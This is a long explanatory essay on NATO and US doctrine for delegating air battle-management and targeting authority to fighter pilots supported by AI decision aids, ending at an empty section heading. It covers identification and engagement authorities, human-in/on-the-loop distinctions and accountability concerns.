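# Delegating command and control to AI-supported fighter aircraft: doctrinal limits and human judgment

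## What is handed over when command and control moves to a fighter?

Command and control (C2) is the authority to direct military forces and the process of steering them. In air warfare, most of it is exercised from an air operations centre, the headquarters that plans, tasks and directs air operations. But NATO has long let commanders pass some air-defence work to the crew of an AWACS, an aircraft with a long-range radar and controllers on board, and even to a fighter. Since about 2021, officers and industry planners have proposed delegating much more. Verney and Vinçotte (2021), in *Human-On-the-Loop*, argued for managing the air battle at every level, "when necessary down to the fighter aircraft", with artificial intelligence (AI) preparing the pilot's decisions. Both are retired French Air Force officers who later advised Airbus on the Future Combat Air System, a European combat aircraft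 programme, so their employer had a commercial interest in the idea.

The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-0.1, Command and Control* (2025) defines command as the authority and responsibility to lead an organisation in accomplishing a mission, and control as the authority that lets a commander employ forces to that end. Both belong to a commander. Pilots and controllers use "control" more loosely, and will say that an AWACS crew controls the fighters it guides. The U.S. Air Force calls that activity battle management: directing weapons, sensors and support as the fight unfolds, within the level of risk that the commander accepts. It includes identifying the tracks on a radar display (each track stands for one aircraft or missile), pairing weapons with targets and positioning aircraft. Verney and Vinçotte write of a crew member with "control authority", but they would move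 battle management into the cockpit, not command of an air force.

Some battle-management decisions require a formal right. Identification authority is the right to declare a track friendly, neutral or hostile, and engagement authority is the right to order an attack on it. An officer can hold one without the other. For example, a commander might let a pilot shoot at tracks that an AWACS crew has declared hostile, but not let the pilot make that declaration. Rules of engagement are a commander's directives on the circumstances in which units may use force, and on its degree and manner. They limit whoever holds these rights, so a pilot with engagement authority still may not fire where the rules forbid it.

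### One mission, from headquarters to cockpit

Before the pilots of eight fighters start their engines to go and destroy a bridge, other people have already chosen the target, the aircraft and the time. NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for Air and Space Operations* (2026) describes who makes these decisions. The joint commander, who directs land, sea and air forces together, decides how much of the air effort each objective will receive. The air component commander, the officer in charge of air operations, turns that decision into a plan. Planning staff then match weapons to targets and aircraft to missions, and publish the result as an air tasking order, which normally covers 24 hours. They prepare several of these orders at once. The order goes to the wing, whose operations centre checks that the task is feasible, sets launch times and assigns the mission to a squadron. The squadron then prepares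 the flight.

In the air, one of the fighter pilots leads as mission commander. The U.S. Air Force describes a mission commander as leading a large flying mission, usually with several types of aircraft, from tactical planning through execution, with latitude to build and adapt the tasks along the way. But the mission commander acts on the air component commander's authority and has no command responsibility over the units in the formation. In the example, the mission commander can change how the formation attacks the bridge, but someone else decides whether the bridge is worth attacking.

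Two other posts follow the flight. An air control centre on the ground manages the battle in its area in real time, directing crewed and uncrewed aircraft as well as surface-to-air missile units. An AWACS crew can do similar work from the air, with a radar that covers areas surface radars cannot reach. If enemy fighters take off to meet the formation, controllers in one of these posts would normally spot them and direct a response. At headquarters, the combat operations division monitors the whole tasking order and can add, cancel or retarget flights.

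Now a mobile missile launcher that planners did not know about appears near the route. Attacking it would be dynamic targeting, which is the attack of targets identified too late for the planned daily tasking. Headquarters would ordinarily decide whether to send the fighters after it. According to NATO, the air component commander may delegate to the mission commander of a ground, airborne or maritime C2 platform, such as an AWACS, the authority to redirect flights to higher-priority targets, provided that headquarters is told of every change. The newer proposals would let the fighter pilot make such decisions. The pilot might judge that the launcher matters more than the bridge, split the formation, and call on a warship to fire at the launcher or on a cyber unit to disrupt its communications. Pilots have always made decisions about their own aircraft, but with C2 in the cockpit they would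 also direct other people's forces.

The example is "multi-domain" because it includes a warship and a cyber unit. A domain is a sphere of military activity, and Verney and Vinçotte use five: land, air, sea, space and cyberspace. A multi-domain operation combines actions in more than one of them. The older term "joint" means that at least two armed services take part, so a navy jet and an air force jet can fight jointly without leaving the air domain. The proposed list of functions that a commander could delegate across all five domains is called Multi-Domain Tactical Functions (MDTF). It builds on NATO's existing list for air defence, the Tactical Battle Management Functions (TBMF).

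Some of the aircraft under the pilot's direction may be uncrewed. An uncrewed collaborative aircraft is a combat drone that flies with crewed aircraft and carries out tasks with some autonomy. It might carry extra missiles, decoys or sensors. *Cockpit or Command Center*, a study from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, reported in 2024 that the U.S. Air Force envisaged a force of more than 1,000. Either a pilot flying alongside or a distant headquarters could direct these drones, and the study examines that choice.

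### Authority, tasks, advice and data

People use "delegation" for at least four different things, and the launcher helps to keep them apart.

Suppose the air component commander's orders allow the mission commander to divert fighters against any launcher of this type. Those orders delegate authority to a person. The pilot gains a right, even if the aircraft carries no new equipment.

Suppose instead that the pilot tells the aircraft's software to keep two drones between the formation and the launcher, and the software sets their courses and speeds without needing the pilot's approval for each change. The pilot has delegated a task to software. Such delegation matters more when the task is choosing what a drone shoots at than when it is steering the drone.

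Software can also advise the pilot. It might rank three ways of attacking the launcher and wait for the pilot to pick one. The pilot still formally makes the decision, but the ranking may influence it a good deal if there are only ten seconds left to choose.

Finally, a data link may simply put the launcher's position on the pilot's display. This is only data sharing, which gives the pilot more information but no more authority to act, and it is the easiest of the four to oversell. Verney and Vinçotte place great weight on a combat cloud, a network that shares data and software services among aircraft, ships, ground units and satellites, and they describe it as the means of redistributing control during a mission. Such a network can distribute information and options, but authority has to come from a commander. A pilot with the authority to divert aircraft also needs a picture of the wider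 battle to use that authority well. The U.S. Air Force accordingly wants subordinate commanders to have the capability, capacity and authority to run operations before a superior distributes control to them.

None of this transfers responsibility. Under FM 6-0, an older U.S. Army manual on command, commanders can delegate authority but not responsibility. Subordinates answer to the commander for how they use the authority, and the commander remains responsible for what they do with it. The commander who let the pilot divert fighters is therefore responsible for that decision, which surely includes the choice of pilot and the limits set in advance. Software cannot answer to anyone, so if a pilot hands it a task, a person must still be responsible. NATO policy requires clear human responsibility wherever weapons have AI applications, but it is much harder to say which person should be responsible.

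### In, on and out of the loop

People usually describe software's share in a decision by the human's position relative to a "loop", or decision cycle. The best-known is the American colonel John Boyd's cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting. A human in the loop chooses each action. A human on the loop supervises and can veto. When the human is out of the loop, the system acts without human intervention.

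These terms have a more exact meaning in American weapons policy. Under Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon last revised in January 2023 as far as the published summaries show, a weapon with a human in the loop engages only targets that an operator has selected, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2020). An operator on the loop can monitor an engagement and halt it. A weapon with the human out of the loop can select and engage targets once somebody has activated it, according to the 2024 *Defense Primer*. The Congressional Research Service notes that the categories depend mainly on the operator's role and much less on the weapon's sophistication. These categories may change because a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026, discussed in CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, ordered an update of the directive within 90 days.

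Verney and Vinçotte applied the terms for weapons to C2. In their version, an officer in the loop develops the options, picks one and sees it through, perhaps with software tools. A fighter crew on the loop supervises an AI that develops the solutions, and can choose a different solution or refuse a sequence of actions. They think this arrangement suits a cockpit best, because the tempo is high and the crew has little time. They would take the human out of the loop only in exceptional cases, such as missile defence, where events move too fast for sound human judgment. Even then, they would allow only rule-based software, for a limited time and after extensive testing.

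Their description of the supervising crew fits both software that waits for the pilot's consent and software that goes ahead unless the pilot objects. A distracted pilot would cause a delay in the first case, but would in effect approve an attack in the second. In the plain sense of the terms, the pilot is in the loop when the software gives advice and waits for consent, and on the loop when the software will act unless stopped.

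The terms also apply to one decision at a time, and a mission involves many. A pilot may personally release every weapon, and so be in the loop by any definition, after software has already sorted forty tracks and marked three of them as hostile. DiNapoli (2026), in *The End of the Loop*, argues that the loop concept suited simpler, linear systems and is no longer useful now that systems are more complex. On the related question of definitions, the CSIS paper on autonomy argues that the software that fuses sensor data and selects targets should count as a weapon system in its own right. "The human is in the loop" is still useful shorthand, but it means very little unless the reader knows which decision it refers to.

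### Why delegate at all?

Advocates give two reasons for delegating command and control: time and survival. Verney and Vinçotte argue that targets move and hide faster than they used to, so a launcher may have driven off before headquarters answers a request. NATO similarly observes that no single person is likely to have the awareness to manage every air activity at once. An enemy can also bomb a headquarters or jam its links, and forces that can direct themselves could keep fighting if that happened. The U.S. Air Force regards exclusive reliance on theatre-level direction as both a vulnerability and an invitation to attack.

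The two reasons support different arrangements, which advocates tend not to distinguish clearly. If time is the problem, the pilot needs the authority even when every radio works. A conditions-based authority may be enough for survival, with the commander granting it in advance and it taking effect only when a stated condition is met, such as loss of communications. The survival argument also fits somewhat poorly with the proposed technology. Verney and Vinçotte want AI to help the pilot by sorting through large amounts of data that arrive over satellite links, but an enemy able to cut off the headquarters may well be able to cut those links too.

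The first of two fears about delegating control is loss of coordination. NATO keeps control central partly to stop uncoordinated users from sending aircraft against impractical objectives or splitting them into packages too small to concentrate force. The CSIS study of collaborative aircraft describes a squadron of fighters with drones that is hunting enemy aircraft when a command post learns that an enemy squadron is about to attack a valuable aircraft hundreds of miles away. The command post can send the drones to protect that aircraft and leave the fighters to continue at greater risk. A pilot in the sweep, who may not know about the distant threat, is badly placed to make that decision. The U.S. Air Force warns that excess authority can produce "chaotic, uncoordinated operations", but also that subordinates with too little may overstep their limits.

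The second fear is for human judgment. The CSIS analysts worry about pilots who must manage more information than a mind can process, while under physical stress and fearing for their lives. Software is supposed to reduce that load, but the load also makes it hard for pilots to check what the software proposes. Verney and Vinçotte see "no evident ethical issues" with a human on the loop so long as the AI is trusted and reliable, and their argument depends almost entirely on that condition. According to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report of June 2026, revised US targeting doctrine anticipates AI that initiates actions while humans monitor, and acknowledges that relying exclusively on AI raises serious moral and legal dilemmas. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions.

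Whether a fighter should take on more command and control therefore depends on three questions. Which decisions may a commander delegate to a pilot, and which of those may the pilot pass on to software? When is delegating a decision better than keeping it at headquarters? Who is accountable if the software misreads a track and the pilot diverts the formation toward a launcher that turns out to be a fuel truck?

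## How did air defence come to delegate battle management as far as the fighter?

NATO's practice of delegating battle management grew out of air defence, mainly because air defenders have so little time. If radar detects a bomber 300 kilometres from an air base, flying towards it at 900 kilometres an hour, the defenders have twenty minutes to identify and stop it, and less if it carries long-range missiles. A commander who approves every step for every aircraft in a large raid will use up much of that time.

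Air defenders also share an unusually good view of the fight, without which speed would not make delegation safe. Radars on land, at sea and in the air feed a recognised air picture, a common display of tracks and their identities, so a commander on the ground and an AWACS crew see roughly the same thing. According to the UK Ministry of Defence's *Joint Air Defence* (2003), most British ground-based missile units had until then worked without this picture. They relied on their own sensors for limited warning and often had to identify aircraft by eye, so commanders kept them under restrictive standing procedures that severely limited what their weapons could do.

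The targets also come in only a few kinds, and each has a measurable height, speed and course. Military aircraft carry transponders that answer a coded challenge, and airliners file flight plans, whereas a truck on a road provides far less identifying information. Commanders can therefore write down much of the reasoning for identifying aircraft beforehand. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Countering Air and Missile Threats* (2007), an American manual, called for an identification matrix, a series of logical steps that takes an operator from the sensor data to a label such as friendly, hostile or unknown.

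Written rules can still fail. One shortcut, formation assessment, applies the identity of one aircraft to others flying close to it, which in the manual's example means within 3 nautical miles and 5,000 feet of height. The Joint Chiefs of Staff warned that if two units use different distances, a friendly aircraft may be treated as hostile, or a hostile one as friendly. Some weapons, including Patriot missile batteries, can also identify tracks automatically. The manual allows this when operators would otherwise be overwhelmed, but not as a replacement for their judgment. Four years before the manual, Patriot batteries had shot down two friendly aircraft during the invasion of Iraq.

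### The fifteen functions

The Tactical Battle Management Functions (TBMF) divide air defence into authorities that a commander can delegate one at a time. The 2003 British publication lists them in full, but the ministry withdrew it in March 2019 without a direct replacement, so NATO's current list may differ.

The air defence commander is responsible for the whole area of operations and can divide a large area into sectors, each with its own commander. A local commander may look after a single base or a group of neighbouring units. A control node directs several ground-based missile units, and a fire unit is a launcher with its crew. The table leaves out the equivalent naval posts.

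| Function | What the holder may do | Lowest level that may hold it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Identification | Give a track an identity | Sector commander for the policy; the post managing tracks on the data link for each track |
| 2. Interrogation | Take action to identify a track by eye | AWACS or missile control node |
| 3. Intervention | Divert an aircraft from its route or mission | AWACS or sector commander |
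| 4. Engagement | Order an attack, or carry one out | Local commander, or a ground fire unit at "weapons free" or "weapons tight" |
| 5. Choice of weapons | Choose between fighters and surface-based weapons | Sector commander |
| 6. Weapon coordination | Use fighters and surface-based weapons in the same airspace at once | Sector commander |
| 7. Control of surface-to-air weapons | Apply weapons control orders to missile units | Missile control node |
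| 8. Patrols | Assign fighters to patrols and areas | Sector commander |
| 9. Emission control | Restrict or permit radar and radio transmissions | The aircraft itself, for air defence aircraft; control node or radar convoy for ground units |
| 10. Deployment | Position mobile surface-based units | Sector commander |
| 11. Tanker positioning | Position refuelling aircraft | Sector commander |
| 12. Airborne early warning | Direct the use of radar aircraft | Sector commander |
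| 13. Communications and data links | Manage the networks | Sector commander |
| 14. Warning | Issue threat and attack warnings | Sector commander for general threats; local commander or control node for a specific attack |
| 15. Readiness | Set how quickly units must be able to act | Local commander or control node |

Seven of the fifteen functions can be delegated no lower than the sector commander. They mostly concern things that many units share, such as tankers, data links and airspace in which a missile could hit a friendly fighter. If one pilot could move the tanker, another might run out of fuel. The list names AWACS for only two functions, sending someone to look at a track and turning an aircraft away. It names fighters only under emission control, so a pilot could hold the authority to switch on the aircraft's own radar, but no other authority on the list.

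The air defence commander uses a "delegation matrix" to record who holds which authority. A delegation can apply to one unit, one area or a fixed period, and the commander can revoke it at any time. The UK Ministry of Defence advised commanders to delegate early, to whichever level could react fastest and most efficiently.

It also relied on what it called control by veto, under which subordinates act on their own initiative while a superior watches and can stop them. This is close to having a human on the loop, except that the superior supervises people rather than software. The superior must be able to see what is happening and reach subordinates by radio.

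### Identify, commit, engage

American doctrine groups the central decisions into three authorities. Two of them, identification and engagement, have direct counterparts in the British list. The third, commit authority, lets its holder assign a unit to prepare for an attack, for example by sending a fighter to intercept a track or telling a missile crew to follow it. Commit authority matches no single British function but overlaps with interrogation, choice of weapons and the assignment of patrols.

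The authority to commit a fighter does not include the authority to order it to shoot, and an officer who holds both must still treat the shot as a separate decision. The Joint Chiefs of Staff explained that commanders typically assign the two authorities to different levels in a tense standoff. Sector commanders can then send up fighters without delay, while a more senior commander keeps the decision to fire so that nobody at a lower level accidentally escalates the conflict.

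A hostile label does not normally give permission to fire either. An operator may apply one because of where and how an aircraft is flying. Shooting normally requires stronger evidence, such as a positive identification by eye or electronic sensors, a hostile act or clear hostile intent. It usually also requires an order.

The UK Ministry of Defence expected commanders to delegate identification further down than engagement, never the other way round. Its own list does not quite follow that principle, because a missile crew on the ground may hold engagement authority while others identify the tracks. This can work if the crew can see the labels those people apply, but it is dangerous otherwise.

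The American manual quoted here is out of date, as the US Air Force's *Summary of Key Changes for AFDP 3-01, Counterair Operations* refers to a newer edition dated 6 April 2023. The Air Force's *Point Defense of Air Bases* (2025), an advisory paper that is not doctrine, lists the manual in an online library that requires a military access card. The paper still names identification, commit and engagement as the air defence authorities, so the basic division has survived even if details have changed.

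### Firing rules and lost contact

A commander who has no time to approve each shot can set a standing condition known as a weapons control status. At "weapons free", a unit may fire at any target not identified as friendly. At "weapons tight", it may fire only at targets identified as hostile. At "weapons hold", it may fire only in self-defence or on a formal order. Because "free" permits fire at unidentified aircraft, a commander who chooses it accepts a greater risk of killing friendly pilots in order to let fewer attackers through.

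Weapons control orders are more immediate and apply whatever the weapons status. "Engage" directs or authorises fire at a particular target. "Cease fire" forbids new launches but lets missiles already in flight continue. "Hold fire" also forbids new launches, and requires the crew to destroy any missiles in flight. Commanders use these restrictions mainly for ground and naval missiles. They can also set a weapons status for aircraft, although the UK Ministry of Defence noted that this was very rare.

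A standing status is especially useful to a unit that has lost contact with its superior, because the unit can apply it without another message. In 2003, British ground-based air defence units mostly worked autonomously in this way. Every unit's commander was always responsible for defending it, and no superior could take away the right of self-defence against a direct attack. At all times, the unit also had to stay at least as ready as its superior had ordered, report what it knew and begin air defence measures without delay when the information warranted them.

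An isolated unit does not gain its superior's full authority, and its freedom to fire depends largely on the last status it received. A missile crew left at "tight" can keep firing at hostile aircraft if it has a reliable way to identify them. A crew left at "hold" can fire only in self-defence, because it cannot receive the formal order it would otherwise need. According to the US Air Force, whether self-defence includes defending others depends on the instructions for the operation. A fighter pilot who has lost radio contact might therefore be entitled to protect the formation but have no clear right to protect a nearby tanker.

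Commanders can also prepare the airspace for poor communications. When the air picture is clear and the links are good, fighters and missile units can share airspace while a controller decides which should attack. The UK Ministry of Defence recommended this arrangement only against an enemy with little or no ability to jam. It told commanders to plan separate zones for fighters and missiles in advance and activate them only when needed. The zones reduce the need for communication but also reduce flexibility.

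### How AWACS crews gained authority

*Future Considerations of BMC2* (Conine, 2014) describes how airborne battle management grew. Conine was a US Air Force officer responsible for long-term requirements at the headquarters of NATO's AWACS force. By his account, battle management's main role until the end of the 1980s was to detect and identify distant aircraft and warn everyone else. In the wars over Iraq, Bosnia and Kosovo in the 1990s, commanders had thousands of sorties to manage, and AWACS-type crews began to control fighters in air-to-air combat, largely by voice because few aircraft had data links.

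After 2001 the work extended to attacks on ground targets. In Afghanistan, crews supported troops and special forces, and passed targeting instructions to aircraft by data link or chat-style programs. Conine attributes this to better technology, which brought control functions from the air operations centre closer to the fighting. He also says NATO AWACS crews hold delegated tactical authorities, which let them act on what they see and work independently of the rest of NATO's air C2 structure.

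Conine's account needs some caution, partly because he was arguing for keeping an aircraft like the one his organisation flew. He does not say which strike decisions the crews could make for themselves, and a crew that passes on a targeting instruction has not necessarily chosen the target. He describes Afghanistan as a permissive environment, so the crews took on this work without an enemy air force to threaten them. He also warns that attacks on satellites could force a return to older methods.

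Doctrine has nevertheless moved in the same direction. In 2003, a British AWACS with an extra command team on board could act as a sector commander, but only for a limited period and where no suitable post on land or at sea was available. In the US Air Force, an air battle manager aboard an AWACS can now receive sector or even regional air defence authority. NATO added AWACS as an identification authority in a more recent edition of its airspace control doctrine.

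### One unknown aircraft, three arrangements

Suppose an unknown aircraft appears 300 kilometres from an air base and flies towards it at 15 kilometres a minute. If it carries missiles with a range of 150 kilometres, the defenders have ten minutes before it can launch them. Two fighters are on patrol, an AWACS is watching, and a missile battery guards the base. For illustration, assume headquarters takes one minute to answer each request.

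In this example, the air defence commander's staff hold every battle management function at the centre. They have already positioned the missile battery, sent up the patrol, chosen where the AWACS and a tanker will fly, and set up the data links. When the unknown track appears, they issue a warning, raise the battery's readiness and allow the fighters to switch on their radars. The unknown aircraft does not answer the coded challenge and matches no flight plan.

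The fighter leader asks permission to take a closer look, known as interrogation, and headquarters agrees. The leader reports a bomber carrying missiles and asks whether to turn it away. Headquarters approves this intervention, but the bomber flies on. The leader reports again, and headquarters declares the track hostile. Staff then choose the fighters rather than the battery and, because both could otherwise fire into the same airspace, order the battery to hold fire. When the leader asks permission to shoot, headquarters orders the engagement. The four exchanges take four minutes, during which the bomber flies 60 kilometres.

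**Functions delegated to AWACS.** The commander now delegates interrogation and intervention to the AWACS crew, as the British list allowed. The crew can send the fighters to look at the bomber and try to turn it away without asking headquarters. Headquarters still identifies the track and orders the attack, but the wait falls to two minutes, or 30 kilometres of the bomber's flight. If the crew also acts as sector commander, it can make the remaining decisions, including the choice between the fighters and the battery. The air defence commander keeps a veto but may have only seconds to use it.

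This time, the commander gives the leader authority over interrogation, intervention, identification and engagement in one patrol area for two hours. The leader inspects the bomber, tries to turn it away, declares it hostile and shoots it down. The leader doesn't have to wait for an answer from headquarters, so the attack can go ahead even if the radio has failed.

But the leader is now the only person checking a visual identification. In 1994, American fighter pilots visually misidentified two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq and shot them down. Staff at headquarters might also know something the leader does not, for example that a friendly bomber with a broken transponder is on its way home.

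The other eleven functions stay with the people who already perform them. Someone still has to stop the missile battery from firing into the leader's airspace, warn the base and move the tanker for the next patrol. The leader has neither the time nor enough information about the wider battle to do this during an interception. Even in air defence, then, delegating to a fighter means moving a few urgent decisions into the cockpit while other people continue to manage the battle around it.

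### How far has authority reached the cockpit?

The public evidence for the third arrangement is thin. Verney and Vinçotte state that commanders can already delegate TBMF to a fighter, but they cite no document for it. The British list, which has a single entry for aircraft, does not support their claim. NATO may have changed its rules since 2003, or its own list may allow more than the British one did. A weapons status could also produce much the same result, since a pilot patrolling at "tight" could fire at a hostile track without asking again.

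American doctrine gives some indirect support. The US Air Force's *Counterair Operations* (2019), an edition since replaced, observed that modern communications allow senior commanders to direct missions from outside the cockpit, and that some had come close to doing so in recent operations. It judged this seldom, if ever, appropriate for counterair, the fight for control of the air, because it may not hold up in a fast, demanding battle. This is a reason to leave pilots free to carry out their missions, but it does not show that they hold identification or engagement authority.

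The Baltic may offer a more direct example. In peacetime, NATO fighters intercept unidentified aircraft under a long chain of command. The Joint Air Power Competence Centre's *Joint ISR and Air C2* traces it from the Supreme Allied Commander Europe (SACEUR), NATO's senior operational commander, through Allied Air Command to two air operations centres. According to Großwald's July 2026 report, *NATO Converts Baltic Air Policing Into an Air Defence Mission*, NATO leaders meeting in Ankara agreed to convert the Baltic patrols into an air defence mission. SACEUR would hold engagement authority and delegate it through the operations centre at Uedem, in Germany, to the cockpit.

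Estonia's defence minister, Hanno Pevkur, said that "there are no longer any restrictions preventing the pilot from pressing the button". Großwald is a small outlet, so its account of the delegation deserves caution until NATO publishes the terms. Pevkur may have meant only that national governments no longer have to approve a shot, in which case the operations centre would still give the order to fire.

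Even if pilots do hold these authorities, they hold them only for air defence, as Verney and Vinçotte acknowledge. The fifteen functions cover finding, identifying and stopping aircraft and missiles, and managing the units that do so. A fighter leader who held all fifteen could shoot down the bomber, but the functions would not give the leader authority to send other aircraft to attack its base or to ask a warship to do so. A list of delegable functions could cover more than air defence. Navies already had a parallel set of numbered duties for every kind of maritime warfare, and the UK Ministry of Defence mentioned a proposal to NATO for a joint master list and wrote that the TBMF might cover all aspects of air battle management. The wider MDTF are still a proposal.

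## What would extending these functions to every kind of mission involve?

The Multi-Domain Tactical Functions (MDTF) would extend NATO's list of air defence functions to every kind of mission. Airbus and Dassault, the French maker of the Rafale fighter, developed them in a joint study for the Future Combat Air System (FCAS). France and Germany launched that programme in 2017, and Spain joined in 2020. The three countries wanted a new fighter, drones to fly with it and a combat cloud to connect them.

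In 2021 Verney and Vinçotte proposed the functions as a possible framework for about 2040. They reasoned that air defenders delegate successfully because they share a picture of the fight, coordinate their actions and decide quickly, and that other missions need the same things. That is true, but other missions may lack the shared picture they need.

Their co-author Laurent le Quement also worked for Airbus, as head of marketing for FCAS. The essays are best read as a supplier's case for a product that did not yet exist. They illustrate the idea but do not report a trial of it.

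### A fictional war in 2040

The fullest account of the idea is a fictional scenario in *The Multi-Domain Combat Cloud in Light of Future Air Operations* (Verney and Vinçotte, 2022), in which a country attacks its own ethnic minority and NATO campaigns to stop it under a United Nations mandate. NATO uses a squadron of new fighters with drones, some older fighters, an aircraft with controllers aboard, satellites, cyber units, special forces and a carrier group. At first the air component commander leads while the navy and special forces assist. Satellites, troops on the ground and signs of unrest on social networks indicate where trouble is starting, and fighters fly over the area as a show of force.

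No command and control functions move to the cockpit until the second phase, when the enemy fires missiles at villages and switches on its long-range air defences. NATO spreads its aircraft over several small bases because one large base would be an easy target. The air component commander expects some of these bases to lose contact with headquarters, so he or she tells their commanders in advance what the campaign must achieve and gives them conditions-based authorities. The mission commander in the air then receives control of two functions, depending on how well the bases can still communicate with the fighters.

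The first is dynamic targeting, and the second is time-sensitive reconnaissance, which means deciding where sensors should look when the information will soon be useless. Reconnaissance is the safer of the two, but it can still affect other forces. A pilot who points a satellite at a suspected launcher may be taking it away from troops who were relying on it. Verney and Vinçotte add that the fighters could take on "broader control responsibilities" if needed, alongside the controllers in the larger aircraft, but they do not say what these are.

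Senior commanders keep much of their authority even in this story, which is meant to show the benefits of delegation. The joint commander, not a pilot, decides whether the air or maritime commander gets the fighters and a missile-armed frigate, and can move them from hour to hour in case something suddenly threatens the carrier. To change the air tasking order, the maritime commander coordinates with the joint commander and then sends a request to the air component commander. Later, when NATO prepares an amphibious landing, the maritime commander takes the lead and can delegate control to a ship.

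### What the combat cloud would do

Verney and Vinçotte complain that each military community has its own software, which makes it hard to combine their effects. A headquarters may match weapons with targets using a program that a fighter cannot run. To hand that job to the fighter, headquarters would have to talk the pilot through it by radio.

The combat cloud would replace this patchwork with shared services, which are pieces of software that any authorised system can use, just as many phone apps use the same map. If the weapon-matching service works at headquarters, in the controllers' aircraft and in the fighter, a commander can move the job among them during the mission. Verney and Vinçotte list operational need, the platforms available, the state of communications and the workload at each post as reasons to move it.

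The cloud would also organise people by task. Everyone involved in hunting a launcher, from the joint commander to the pilot, would share information until the hunt ended, whatever their service. A single aircraft would not have to do everything. One drone might find the launcher, a second might jam its radar and a ship might fire at it.

When the link to headquarters fails, the units that can still communicate with one another would form what Verney and Vinçotte call an opportunistic network, an idea they took from a 2018 US Marine Corps handbook on fighting from small, scattered bases. Four fighters and six drones, for example, might keep exchanging radar tracks over short-range links. They would have the data from their own sensors and whatever headquarters had sent before the link failed.

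Moving control in real time can leave people unsure who holds it. Air defenders mostly avoid this problem because their delegation matrix records who holds each authority, and people can learn it before they take off. Suppose headquarters transfers a drone to a pilot and the link drops before the pilot's acknowledgement arrives. Headquarters may believe the pilot has the drone while the pilot is still waiting for it, and nobody directs it. Or both may send it orders. Verney and Vinçotte discuss at length why control should move but say very little about how two people would confirm the transfer.

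### One launcher, step by step

Dynamic targeting usually follows six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. "Fixing" a target means establishing what it is and where it is, accurately enough to use a weapon against it. "Targeting" it means choosing a weapon, checking the attack against the rules and obtaining approval.

The table covers the earlier example of a mobile launcher that appears while eight fighters are on their way to a bridge. The middle column follows NATO's ordinary division of work, and the last column applies the principles of the MDTF. Actual orders could divide the work differently.

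| Step | Who holds it today | Who would hold it under the proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Find | Headquarters plans the reconnaissance; any crew may report what it sees | The mission commander can redirect drones and ask for satellite coverage; software searches the combined data |
| Fix | Intelligence staff compare sources and identify the vehicle | Software suggests an identity and position; the mission commander accepts or rejects them |
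| Track | Headquarters, or a C2 aircraft acting for it, assigns a sensor | The mission commander assigns a drone; software passes the track from one sensor to the next |
| Target | Headquarters approves the attack and chooses the weapon; the crew of a C2 aircraft may redirect flights if the commander has delegated this | Software ranks the options; the mission commander picks or vetoes one within limits set beforehand |
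| Engage | Whoever holds engagement authority gives the order; the pilot fires | The mission commander gives the order to fighters and drones, and to a ship or cyber unit if its own commander has made it available |
| Assess | The crew reports by radio; headquarters judges the result and decides whether to attack again | The mission commander makes the first judgment and may order a second attack; headquarters judges the effect on the campaign |

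The greatest change is in the fourth step. Suppose, for illustration, that the launcher will drive off fifteen minutes after a drone first notices it. Finding and fixing it takes four minutes, headquarters needs eight to approve an attack, and the fighters need five to get within range and hit it. The total is seventeen minutes, so the attack comes two minutes too late. If the mission commander can use software to make the decision in two minutes instead, the total falls to eleven, and the attack succeeds with four minutes to spare.

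A quick decision helps less if the best weapon is far away. A cruise missile flying 15 kilometres a minute from a frigate 300 kilometres away takes twenty minutes to arrive, so the launcher escapes no matter who gives the order. To hit it in time, the frigate would have to be within about 135 kilometres, and somebody would have to track the launcher for the missile's whole flight. The multi-domain idea is appealing because a pilot can choose from many weapons, but most of them may be too far away to hit a moving target.

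What headquarters was doing in those eight minutes also matters. Some of the time is spent waiting, because a message is in a queue or an officer is busy with another target. Delegation can eliminate that delay with little loss. Staff spend the rest checking for friendly troops nearby, comparing the location with a list of protected sites, estimating the harm to civilians and perhaps consulting a lawyer. A pilot who decides in two minutes has either skipped those checks or left them to software. Verney and Vinçotte present the shorter decision cycle as a gain without separating waiting from checking, and I think the case for delegation depends heavily on how much of the time each takes.

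The last step, assessment, is difficult even now. In *C2 Air multi domain or the art of mastering complexity*, the French Major General Louis Péna described it as generally the weak link in command structures. He explained that an air force receives three reports on an attack: the crews send one by radio during the action, intelligence officers usually send the next just afterwards, and the staff produce a fuller one later. He wanted combat units to take over part of the staff's analysis to save time. But the pilot who has just attacked the launcher may see only smoke, and would have to decide on a second attack with less evidence than the staff would have had.

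### Why a launcher is harder than a bomber

A vehicle on a road has no transponder or flight plan to help identify it. It can hide under trees, stop beside similar vehicles or turn out to be a decoy. A sensor might put the probability that the vehicle is a launcher at 80 per cent, but that estimate would be unreliable if nobody had tested the sensor against fuel trucks in that region.

Delay also tends to do less harm when the target is on the ground. If nobody stops the bomber, it attacks the base. A launcher preparing to fire is just as urgent, but if it is driving away, there may be another chance to attack it tomorrow. The argument for letting a pilot decide alone is therefore much stronger for some ground targets than for others, even of the same type.

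Attacking ground targets can also put civilians at greater risk than air combat does. Wreckage from a bomber can kill people on the ground, but a launcher may be parked next to an apartment building when the missile hits it. The pilot needs to know who is in the building at that hour, which radar cannot show. Verney and Vinçotte accept that avoiding such harm is essential and that the legal framework is often difficult to translate into realistic operational guidance. Yet they expect AI to offer the pilot options that comply with the rules of engagement. If experienced officers struggle to write usable guidance for one another, writing it for software will surely be harder.

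The other services have their own plans for their weapons. A frigate's captain may be saving missiles to defend the carrier. A cyber unit may have spent months gaining access to an enemy network, and using it to disable one launcher could reveal the access to the enemy. A pilot is unlikely to know about either. In some areas, it is unclear who could lend the pilot anything. Péna noted that land, air, sea, space and cyberspace each have, or will have, a permanent French command, but that information and the electromagnetic spectrum do not.

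Coalitions add national caveats, which are restrictions that a government places on what its forces may do under allied command. One country might let its drones search for launchers but not attack them, or might want its own officer to approve every strike. The pilot would need to know the restrictions on each drone, ship and aircraft in the formation. Software could display them, but someone would have to keep them up to date, since a government may change them during a campaign. France would have particular reason to be careful about letting a pilot choose among the forces of several nations. Péna described its joint command methods as highly vertical and the president's role as central.

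None of these difficulties rules out delegation beyond air defence. A commander could let a pilot attack launchers of one type, in an area without civilians, using only the formation's own weapons. That would be useful, but much more limited than extending the functions to all missions and domains.

### The command fighter

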